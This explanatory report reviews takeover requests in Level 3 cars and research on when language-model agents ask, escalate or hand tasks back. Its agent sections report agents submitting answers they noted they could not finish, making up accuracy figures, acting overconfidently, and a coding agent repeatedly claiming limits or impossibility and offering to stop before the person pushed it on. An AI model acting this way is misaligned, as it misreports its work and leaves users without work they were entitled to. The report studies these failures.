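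The regulation requires the car to recognise every situation in which it needs the driver. But for an unplanned event or a fault, the car's duty to ask the driver to take over starts only once it detects the problem, so these deadlines don't protect against failures it doesn't detect.

### From the request to standstill

| Seconds after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Shows a light with a sound or vibration, and stops films and other distractions on its built-in screens |
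| 4 at the latest | Escalates the warning and adds vibration if it has not already done so |
| 10 at the earliest | Switches on its hazard lights and begins the safe stop |
| 13 at the earliest, in most cases | Changes lanes to reach a safer place, if it can |
| About 17 | Comes to rest, if it brakes at the normal limit from 100 km/h in its own lane |

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond. It may slow down, but it should not stop unless it has to, for example because something is blocking the road. The rule about screens does not affect a phone in the driver's hand.

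Ten seconds is longer than the 7 seconds that experimenters commonly give drivers, and nearly four times the average takeover time in their studies. The system also cannot switch off when the ten seconds are up, because Regulation 157 requires a safe stop as a fallback. In the worked example on handovers, one car crashed whenever nobody responded, and the regulation forbids that design.

Drivers can take over at any point, including during the stop. They can steer, brake or accelerate while holding the wheel, or they can take hold of it and let the car confirm that they are attentive. The car counts drivers as attentive if they look mainly at the road, look at the mirrors or turn their head towards the driving task. Drivers can do any of these without understanding the situation, and a camera that mistakes looking at a phone for looking at the road, as Ford's did, could wrongly confirm that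 a driver is attentive. The car may, however, weaken or ignore a sudden wrench of the wheel that would cause a collision.

### Hazards that leave no time to ask

When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car itself, rather than the driver, to brake as hard as necessary, swerve where appropriate, or do both. The car may also delay handing over control until the danger has passed. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 metres per second squared cannot prevent it. At 100 km/h, that means a stationary obstacle less than about 77 metres away.

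Uber's test car did almost the opposite. It waited a second without braking and then sounded an alert. A Level 3 car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at any speed at which the system operates, whereas Ford designed BlueCruise not to slow for one at high speed. At speeds up to 60 km/h, a Level 3 car must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses its path, but above that it only has to try to reduce the risk of a collision.

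After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or braking, the car may begin the safe stop at once. The rules allow for the fact that a car in this condition may no longer meet all the regulation's requirements.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted rules on 24 June 2026 that extend to fully driverless cars. One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for the parties to a separate agreement, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

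Neither version has taken effect automatically. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The global version applies in a country only after that country has written it into its own rules, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator.

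The new rules rely less on fixed pass marks than Regulation 157 does. Manufacturers must instead present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and monitor their cars after sale, according to a session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the global rules but objected that nobody can yet measure one of their central standards, driving at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver".

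The rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", who must take over when asked, from systems that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide from a vehicle security company, explains that a system that needs a fallback user must check that the user is ready before transferring control. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the car must bring itself to what the rules call a "mitigated risk condition".

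One test of readiness is whether the user has looked at the area relevant to driving. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the UN's working papers, describes draft guidance in which that area includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. Looking at just one of these could be enough, depending on the situation.

Some governments want to tighten the handover rules already. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, proposed a set of amendments, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises. One deals with the start of the handover, which they say the adopted text does not clearly define. Others would make the car

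- attempt a safe stop instead of a handover when there is too little time for one
- reduce its control gradually as the driver takes over, and increase it again if the car starts to behave unsafely
- end the handover and make a safe stop if the driver is still not engaged when the time runs out.

Gradual transfer would help drivers who respond in time but then make a mistake, which a safe stop held in reserve cannot do.

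Cars without a fallback user must reach the mitigated risk condition on their own, though they may still get advice from remote staff. A British paper from the same month suggests considering new requirements for what a car does when expected remote support does not arrive, which was the problem in the San Francisco blackout.

### What counts as a safe stop

The term "minimum risk manoeuvre" in Regulation 157 can suggest a safer stop than the regulation guarantees. The manoeuvre ends when the car is stationary or the driver has taken over. The car must choose the stopping place that reduces risk as much as the circumstances allow. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, but it may stop in its own lane if traffic or a fault prevents the move.

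SAE International calls the state the car ends up in a "minimal risk condition". That state may still be too dangerous to count as safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) takes this distinction between minimal risk and safety from earlier work by Stolte and colleagues. For example, stopping between two rows of cones may be the least dangerous option for a car that cannot continue, but it may still expose the passengers to a rear-end crash.

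In the new rules, "mitigated risk condition" means only that the car has reduced the risk. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it should get there or where it should end up. Under this proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. Examples of acceptable end states in the guidance range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking space.

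SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed a higher aim for the guidance, under which cars with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location when they leave the conditions they were designed for. But another SAE paper, *ADS* (2026), points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report a completed stop in one, so a regulator could receive no report of a car that completed its stop in front of a fire station.

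Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, argue that the rules also provide too little guidance on what happens next. They cite a proposal to judge safe stops by how often cars make them, how dangerous the stopping place is and how quickly someone resolves the situation. This would be a better test for robotaxis than whether the car has come to rest, which doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop at the kerb from a forty-minute stop in front of an ambulance.

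European Union rules let a fully automated car leave its stopping place only after the car or a human operator confirms that the cause of the stop is gone. If fog caused the stop, the car can wait for it to clear. Roadworks may last for months, so someone has to drive the car out or tow it. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for such cases. Under Regulation 157, a person has to drive the car away, and the system stays off until the driver next starts the car.

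### China's standard

China published its mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, in August 2026. For Level 3 cars, it prescribes the kind of driver monitoring that Regulation 157 already requires, so the main change is that such monitoring becomes compulsory in the world's largest car market from 1 July 2027. At a UN meeting in January, China's representative said the country had based its rule on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions, according to a session report in UNECE's *ADS* (2026).

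Monitoring can prevent a handover to someone who is asleep or out of the seat, but an alert driver who has been reading will pass the check.

### Who is liable while the driver is responding

Suppose a Level 3 car sends a takeover request and hits a road worker six seconds later, before the driver has touched the wheel. The system was still driving at that moment. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes such a system as performing the driving task "instead of the driver". Regulation 157 leaves liability to national law, but it requires a recorder that can show whether the system or the driver was in control.

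Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, would protect this driver from prosecution for the way the car drove. Once the period for taking over ends, a driver who has not responded is legally responsible again, even if the car is still braking to a stop. Under a separate 2018 act, the insurer compensates the victim when a car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

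German law gives the driver less certainty. The Road Traffic Act treats the person who switched the system on as the driver throughout. The driver may look away, but must take over without delay when the car signals a handover or when it is obvious that the system can no longer handle the situation. The car's keeper is liable to the victim even if not at fault. A court would decide whether six seconds counts as a delay, and so whether the driver is also at fault, which means the ten seconds in the technical rules are not a legal grace period.

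China is still revising its road traffic law. A 2021 draft from the Ministry of Public Security required the driver to monitor the car and its surroundings and be ready to take over at any time, which is closer to a Level 2 driver's duty than a Level 3 driver's. It left the division of responsibility between the driver and the system's developer to other laws.

The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. On that principle, the driver would not be responsible for the collision at six seconds. The manufacturer would also have a reason to keep takeover requests rare and early, because it would bear the cost of accidents that happened while the driver was still getting ready to take over.

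### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew Level 3

In 2026, Mercedes dropped its Level 3 system from the revised S-Class and BMW dropped its own from the 7 Series. The companies gave commercial reasons, including weak demand, cost and limited use, and neither blamed drivers who failed to take over. Even so, some people see the withdrawals as proof that Level 3 failed because of the handover problem.

On German motorways, Mercedes's system worked at up to 95 km/h and BMW's at up to 60 km/h, so for much of a journey the owner had to drive or use a Level 2 system. Weak demand is a plausible explanation, since the option was costly and worked mainly in slow traffic, although a manufacturer might prefer not to mention a safety problem.

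Handovers probably contributed indirectly to the two decisions. A car that must keep driving for ten seconds after detecting a fault, and then stop by itself, needs backup equipment. To go faster than 60 km/h, it must also be able to change lanes during a safe stop, which requires sensors that can judge traffic approaching from behind. These requirements add to the cost. The driver also has to stay awake and ready to respond, which makes the system less attractive to buyers. We can't tell from the companies' explanations how much any of this affected their decisions.

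MB.Drive Assist Pro, which Mercedes is selling instead, also counts against the simple version of the claim. It is a Level 2 system, so it relies on the driver more heavily than Level 3 does, and it avoids the duty to give ten seconds' notice because the driver is supposed to be watching already. UN Regulation No. 171, published on EUR-Lex, treats such systems as performing only part of the driving. In ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the group's automation specialist, Frank Mütze, objects that the driver stays "100% legally responsible" while the car does more and more of the work. Moving from Level 3 to Level 2 therefore relieves the manufacturer of much of the burden of handovers, but the driver gets less warning and bears more of the blame.

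Other companies still plan to sell Level 3. General Motors intends to offer it on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, and Ford announced in January 2026 that it would introduce an eyes-off system in 2028. In December 2025, China's industry ministry approved Level 3 versions of two cars, from Changan and BAIC's Arcfox brand, for use on specified roads. The cars' top speeds under automation are 50 and 80 km/h, so they too will be of little use on a fast-moving motorway.

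## Tests of when language-model agents ask or hand back

A language-model agent carries out a task by using software tools, for example to edit files, search the web or send email. When it is unsure how to proceed, it can ask the user a question and wait, send the decision to a specialist or a stronger model, or return the task unfinished. The first two are forms of expert deferral, and the third is a handover.

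An agent's user can be both the operator and the expert. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug can usually answer its questions and could also finish the job. Someone who asks an agent to prepare a tax return may be unable to do either. If the agent asks this user a question, the answer may be wrong. Handing the task back leaves the user no better off than before, or worse off if the agent has already changed something.

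### Half-finished work

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 100,000 customer records to a new database while its website stays online. The agent moves them in batches, and after each batch the website starts using the new database for those customers. After moving 60,000 records, the agent finds customers with two accounts under one email address, which the new database does not allow.

If the agent hands the task back now, the user has to find out which customers' records have been moved, which database holds their latest orders and whether running the script again would create duplicates. Restoring last night's backup would erase today's orders. An engineer who had done the work by hand would already know most of this.

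The agent could have checked for duplicate addresses before moving anything, when asking a question would have caused only a short delay. It could also have copied every record while the website kept using the old database, then switched the website over at the end. Until the switch, it could have safely stopped at any time and discarded the copy.

The number of steps an agent has taken is a poor guide to how hard its task is to hand back. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 per cent of agents' actions through its public interface were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. That figure may be too low, because some actions, such as the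 steps of a migration, could be reversible when the agent takes them and hard to undo an hour later.

An answer also becomes less useful as the agent works. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, reason that an answer can improve only the work that remains. To measure this, they removed one piece of information from each task and supplied it automatically at a set point in the run. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on their shortest tasks, which take 6 to 20 actions.

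| When the agent got the information | Goal missing | Data source missing |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that does not know the goal has to ask almost immediately, while one that lacks a data source can wait a little longer, perhaps because it can find some of the data by exploring.

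Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint of a run does more harm than no answer, but their results support this only weakly. A late answer is more often useless than harmful. Performance fell clearly below that of runs with no answer in only one case, when a data source was supplied after 90 per cent of the run, and the groups were small. On code repairs, learning a missing rule after 90 per cent of the run still raised the success rate from 56 to 68 per cent.

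They also let three models ask whenever they chose. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, and its first question came 43 per cent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, with its first question about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The questions usually came far too late to recover a missing goal.

### How accurate a model must be before it acts

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on real human decisions. The main tasks were to predict whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher.

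A model first made a prediction, then received that prediction again and chose whether to implement it or escalate the case to a human. Each case included an accuracy signal, such as a statement that 91 per cent of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The researchers could compare cases with different signals to estimate the accuracy at which each model switched from mostly escalating to mostly implementing.

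That switching point was about 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 92 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. For two models, the fitted switching point was above 100 per cent, so they would be expected to escalate most cases even if their predictions were always right. Model size did not explain the differences. The larger of two Qwen models had a higher switching point than the smaller (81 against 56 per cent), but GPT-5-mini had a much lower one than the smaller GPT-5-nano (about 53 against 91 per cent).

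None of these switching points is wrong, because the researchers had not yet told the models how bad an error is compared with escalating. Under Chow's rule, a switching point of 53 per cent is right if an error is about twice as bad as escalating, and 92 per cent is right if it is 12.5 times as bad. A company that installs one of these models without testing it therefore accepts a trade-off between errors and escalations that nobody chose. The figures are approximate because some models' escalation rates did not fall steadily as accuracy rose.

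The researchers then removed the signal to estimate the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. If a model escalated 30 per cent of cases without the signal, and had also escalated 30 per cent when the signal was 85 per cent, they inferred that it was acting as if it were 85 per cent accurate. They made 304 such comparisons, each for one model under one condition, and 66 per cent showed overconfidence.

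An operator who checks only a model's average estimate of its own accuracy can miss large errors. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 per cent on average, close to the true figure of 78 per cent. But its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on some loan applications and 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments.

### Stating the cost and training the rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer carries four times the penalty of escalating. At that ratio, a model should answer only when it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right. They also tried letting the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the choice with the lower penalty.

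| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither change helped Qwen much without the other. Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but Qwen also escalated less, so it acted on too many doubtful cases. Each change alone helped GPT-5-mini, possibly because its lowest setting still allows some reasoning.

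Fine-tuning worked even better. The researchers trained Qwen on written examples of how to read the accuracy from the signal, work out the error rate and multiply it by the cost ratio to see whether acting costs more than escalating. After training, Qwen made the right choice in essentially every case, including on the film task, which was not in its training data.

When the researchers removed the signal, the trained model's score fell from 100 per cent to about 84 per cent on the hotel and loan tasks. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually between 75 and 85 per cent.

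The 84 per cent average understates the problem because it covers cost ratios from 2 to 50. If an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, the threshold is 98 per cent, and any invented figure between 75 and 85 leads to the same choice. When an error cost four times as much, the model was right only 48 to 68 per cent of the time, because the invented figures tended to be too high.

An unfamiliar case comes with no reliable accuracy figure, and the fine-tuning taught the model only to apply the cost rule, not to estimate its own accuracy. An outdated figure might do more harm than a missing one. If the lender changes its policy, a prompt may still state that 91 per cent of such applicants are approved, and the trained model would rely on that figure. One remedy would be to train the model to escalate whenever it has no relevant accuracy figure, but the study did not test this.

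### Choosing at every step who acts

Each case in the escalation study needed one decision, but an agent in the middle of a task may need help for only a few steps. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues call this problem "yield and request control" in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025). A novice agent decides at every step whether it or an expert acts, so it can give up control and later take it back.

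The novice has mastered its training tasks and then faces altered ones, such as a maze of a different size. It has to learn when to hand control to the expert without having encountered the expert or the new tasks. Its score is the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert takes. At the highest penalty, letting the expert take every step gives a score of about zero.

Since the novice cannot practise on the new tasks, the researchers set up a simulation on the old ones. A deliberately weakened agent takes the role of the novice, and the real novice takes the role of the expert. The researchers use this simulation to choose settings, such as how low the novice's confidence must fall before the expert takes over.

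One study compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. No method came first in more than three environments. Calling the expert at random, at a rate chosen in a rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple confidence scores did significantly better than a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 of the 19.

The detector may have done poorly because everything in a new maze looked unfamiliar, so it could not single out the steps that needed help. Yu and colleagues' detector similarly flagged every day at the new river stations. But the researchers tested only one kind of detector in the mazes, so others might do better.

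When the researchers trained a neural network on the new tasks with the expert present, it found substantially better policies in 10 of the environments. A real novice would not have that advantage, but the result suggests that a threshold on a single score is too crude a rule.

The benchmark also makes handovers easier than they would be with human experts. Its experts are programs that take control instantly and already know the situation, and every handover carries the same penalty. In the driving experiments, people needed seconds to understand what was happening, so a human could not trade control back and forth at every step.

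A stronger model comes closer to such an expert. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats the choice as a stopping problem, in which a weaker model keeps updating the probability that its answer will turn out right. If the alternative is to finish the answer alone, it should escalate when

p < q − (cost of escalating ÷ cost of an error) + (cost of the remaining work ÷ cost of an error)

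Here p is the weaker model's chance of being right and q is the stronger model's. The rule is the one deferral theory gives for an imperfect expert, with an extra term for the work that escalating saves. The cost of escalating includes having the stronger model reread the work so far, because it cannot use the weaker model's internal state.

Waiting can also be worthwhile, since the next few words may show whether the answer is going well. In Shaikh's simulation, the rule above escalated 68 per cent of queries, while a rule that allowed for the value of waiting escalated 40 per cent and was more accurate. Neither rule can correct for a model that is confidently wrong. When Shaikh made 30 per cent of the failing answers look like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 per cent, and escalations fell from 47 to 37 per cent of queries, although the model needed just as much help.

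### Too few questions

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack something only a person can supply. Each of the 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps, where a requirement is missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated human, who answers only questions about these gaps.

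The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Code, full information | Code, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

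These pass rates understate how well the models ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61 per cent of the gaps in the database tasks. An agent that resolved each gap with that probability, independently of the others, would resolve all the gaps in a four-gap task about 14 per cent of the time. On the programming tasks, though, no model resolved more than 37 per cent of the gaps.

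Most of the gaps become visible only after work has begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61 to 11 per cent. This makes the advice to ask early harder to follow, but an agent can explore first without changing anything, then ask before it starts to build.

The GPT models usually failed to detect a gap and went ahead on wrong assumptions. Claude often detected one, but in 45 per cent of one group of its failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and still submitted an answer. Better detection would help the GPT models but would do little for an agent that already recognises the problem and carries on.

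Training improved both skills in a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. Trinh and colleagues rewarded the model for each question about a real gap, penalized it a third as much for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. A version trained only on database tasks also improved on programming, and one trained only on programming improved on database tasks, so the model had learned something more general than a list of typical database questions.

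*SWE-Journey*, a test of coding assistants published in October 2026, found that most of them still ask for input on fewer than 20 per cent of turns.

### Too many questions

*LHAW* (2026), a set of tasks with missing information, lists three drawbacks of asking the user a question: it breaks their concentration, delays the work until they answer, and reduces trust if it happens too often. Users who lose patience may start approving whatever the agent proposes, much as drivers may ignore warnings from a car that raises too many false alarms.

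In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) measured how much an agent's questions burden customers and what the questions achieve in customer service. Each question added one point to a burden score, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was avoidable. For example, an agent can avoid asking customers to confirm their only order, but may need to ask whether they would accept a different size. When two conversations had the same number of questions, human judges found the one with the higher score more tiring 75 per cent of the time.

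The researchers then capped the number of questions for eight models, which asked 2.84 per conversation when they had no limit.

| Most questions allowed | Fall in cost to the user | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

Limiting the models to three questions cut the cost to users by over a third but also cut the benefit by a fifth. Telling the models to ask sparingly cut the cost by only 16 per cent.

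The number of questions a model asked poorly predicted how much they helped. On telephone support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than without asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. A single cap for every model would therefore limit the models that ask well. When the researchers applied a modest penalty for taking up the user's attention, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five with one.

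A cap on questions suits customer service, where not knowing a customer's preference leads to a disappointing purchase. But in the database migration, an agent that had used up its questions would have to guess which accounts to delete. A cap should therefore exempt actions that are hard to undo, as this study exempted confirmations that company policy requires.

### Users who do not know the answer

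Asking more questions does not help if the user cannot answer them. In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 74 web tasks, such as booking travel or comparing products. A language model played users of different ages and backgrounds, who described each task in their own words and answered the models' questions.

The agents asked 609 questions, and only 24 per cent were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53 per cent were about something the user had already stated, though some of those were probably confirmations that a cautious user had requested.

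Li and colleagues then forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, which it had done in 38 per cent of cases in the original runs. Task completion on the users' own versions of the requests went from 43.4 to 42.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. When the instructions were already complete and the agent had to change something on a website, completion fell from 58.3 to 47.2 per cent. The simulated users had answered the unnecessary question by adding constraints that the task did not include.

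In one case, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the test's copy of the website had data only for 2024, so all four runs failed. The agent succeeded at the same task when it worked from the original instructions without asking. A real website would have current data, but real users also answer questions about systems they cannot see. An agent should look up what it can and rely on the user only for what the user wants.

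Better questions would also fix only part of the problem. Among cases where a user's version of the task scored lower than the original, only 17 per cent lost points solely because of something the user never mentioned. In 60 per cent, the agent acted on what the user said and still got it wrong.

### How often deployed agents stop

Anthropic analysed half a million sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic's blog post on the study, the agent asked questions in 16.4 per cent of turns on the most complex tasks, and people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent.

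The agent most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). It stopped to clarify a request in 13 per cent of cases and to ask for approval in 11 per cent. When people interrupted the agent, they most often did so to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), which suggests that the agent had failed to ask for something it needed. Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, and it cautions that some of the agent's questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

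New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, perhaps because they were watching more closely or giving it harder work. About one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes without interruption. A user who returns after that long has as much to catch up on as a driver who has been answering messages, but usually has time to read the record of what the agent did.

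Agents can also hand work back too early. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a project in which a person used Claude Code to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a chip's heaviest calculations. The agent asked the person 35 multiple-choice questions, 24 of which included an option to stop or accept the current result. It also claimed 126 times that it had reached a limit or that something was impossible. Every large improvement came after the person rejected such a claim or directed the agent to a different part of the system.

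An automatic rule also sent the agent back to work 59 times when it tried to stop. This was reasonable for kernels, because the person could measure the speed of each version and discard the bad ones. The same rule could do serious damage in the database migration, where the agent might have stopped because it did not know which customer accounts to keep.
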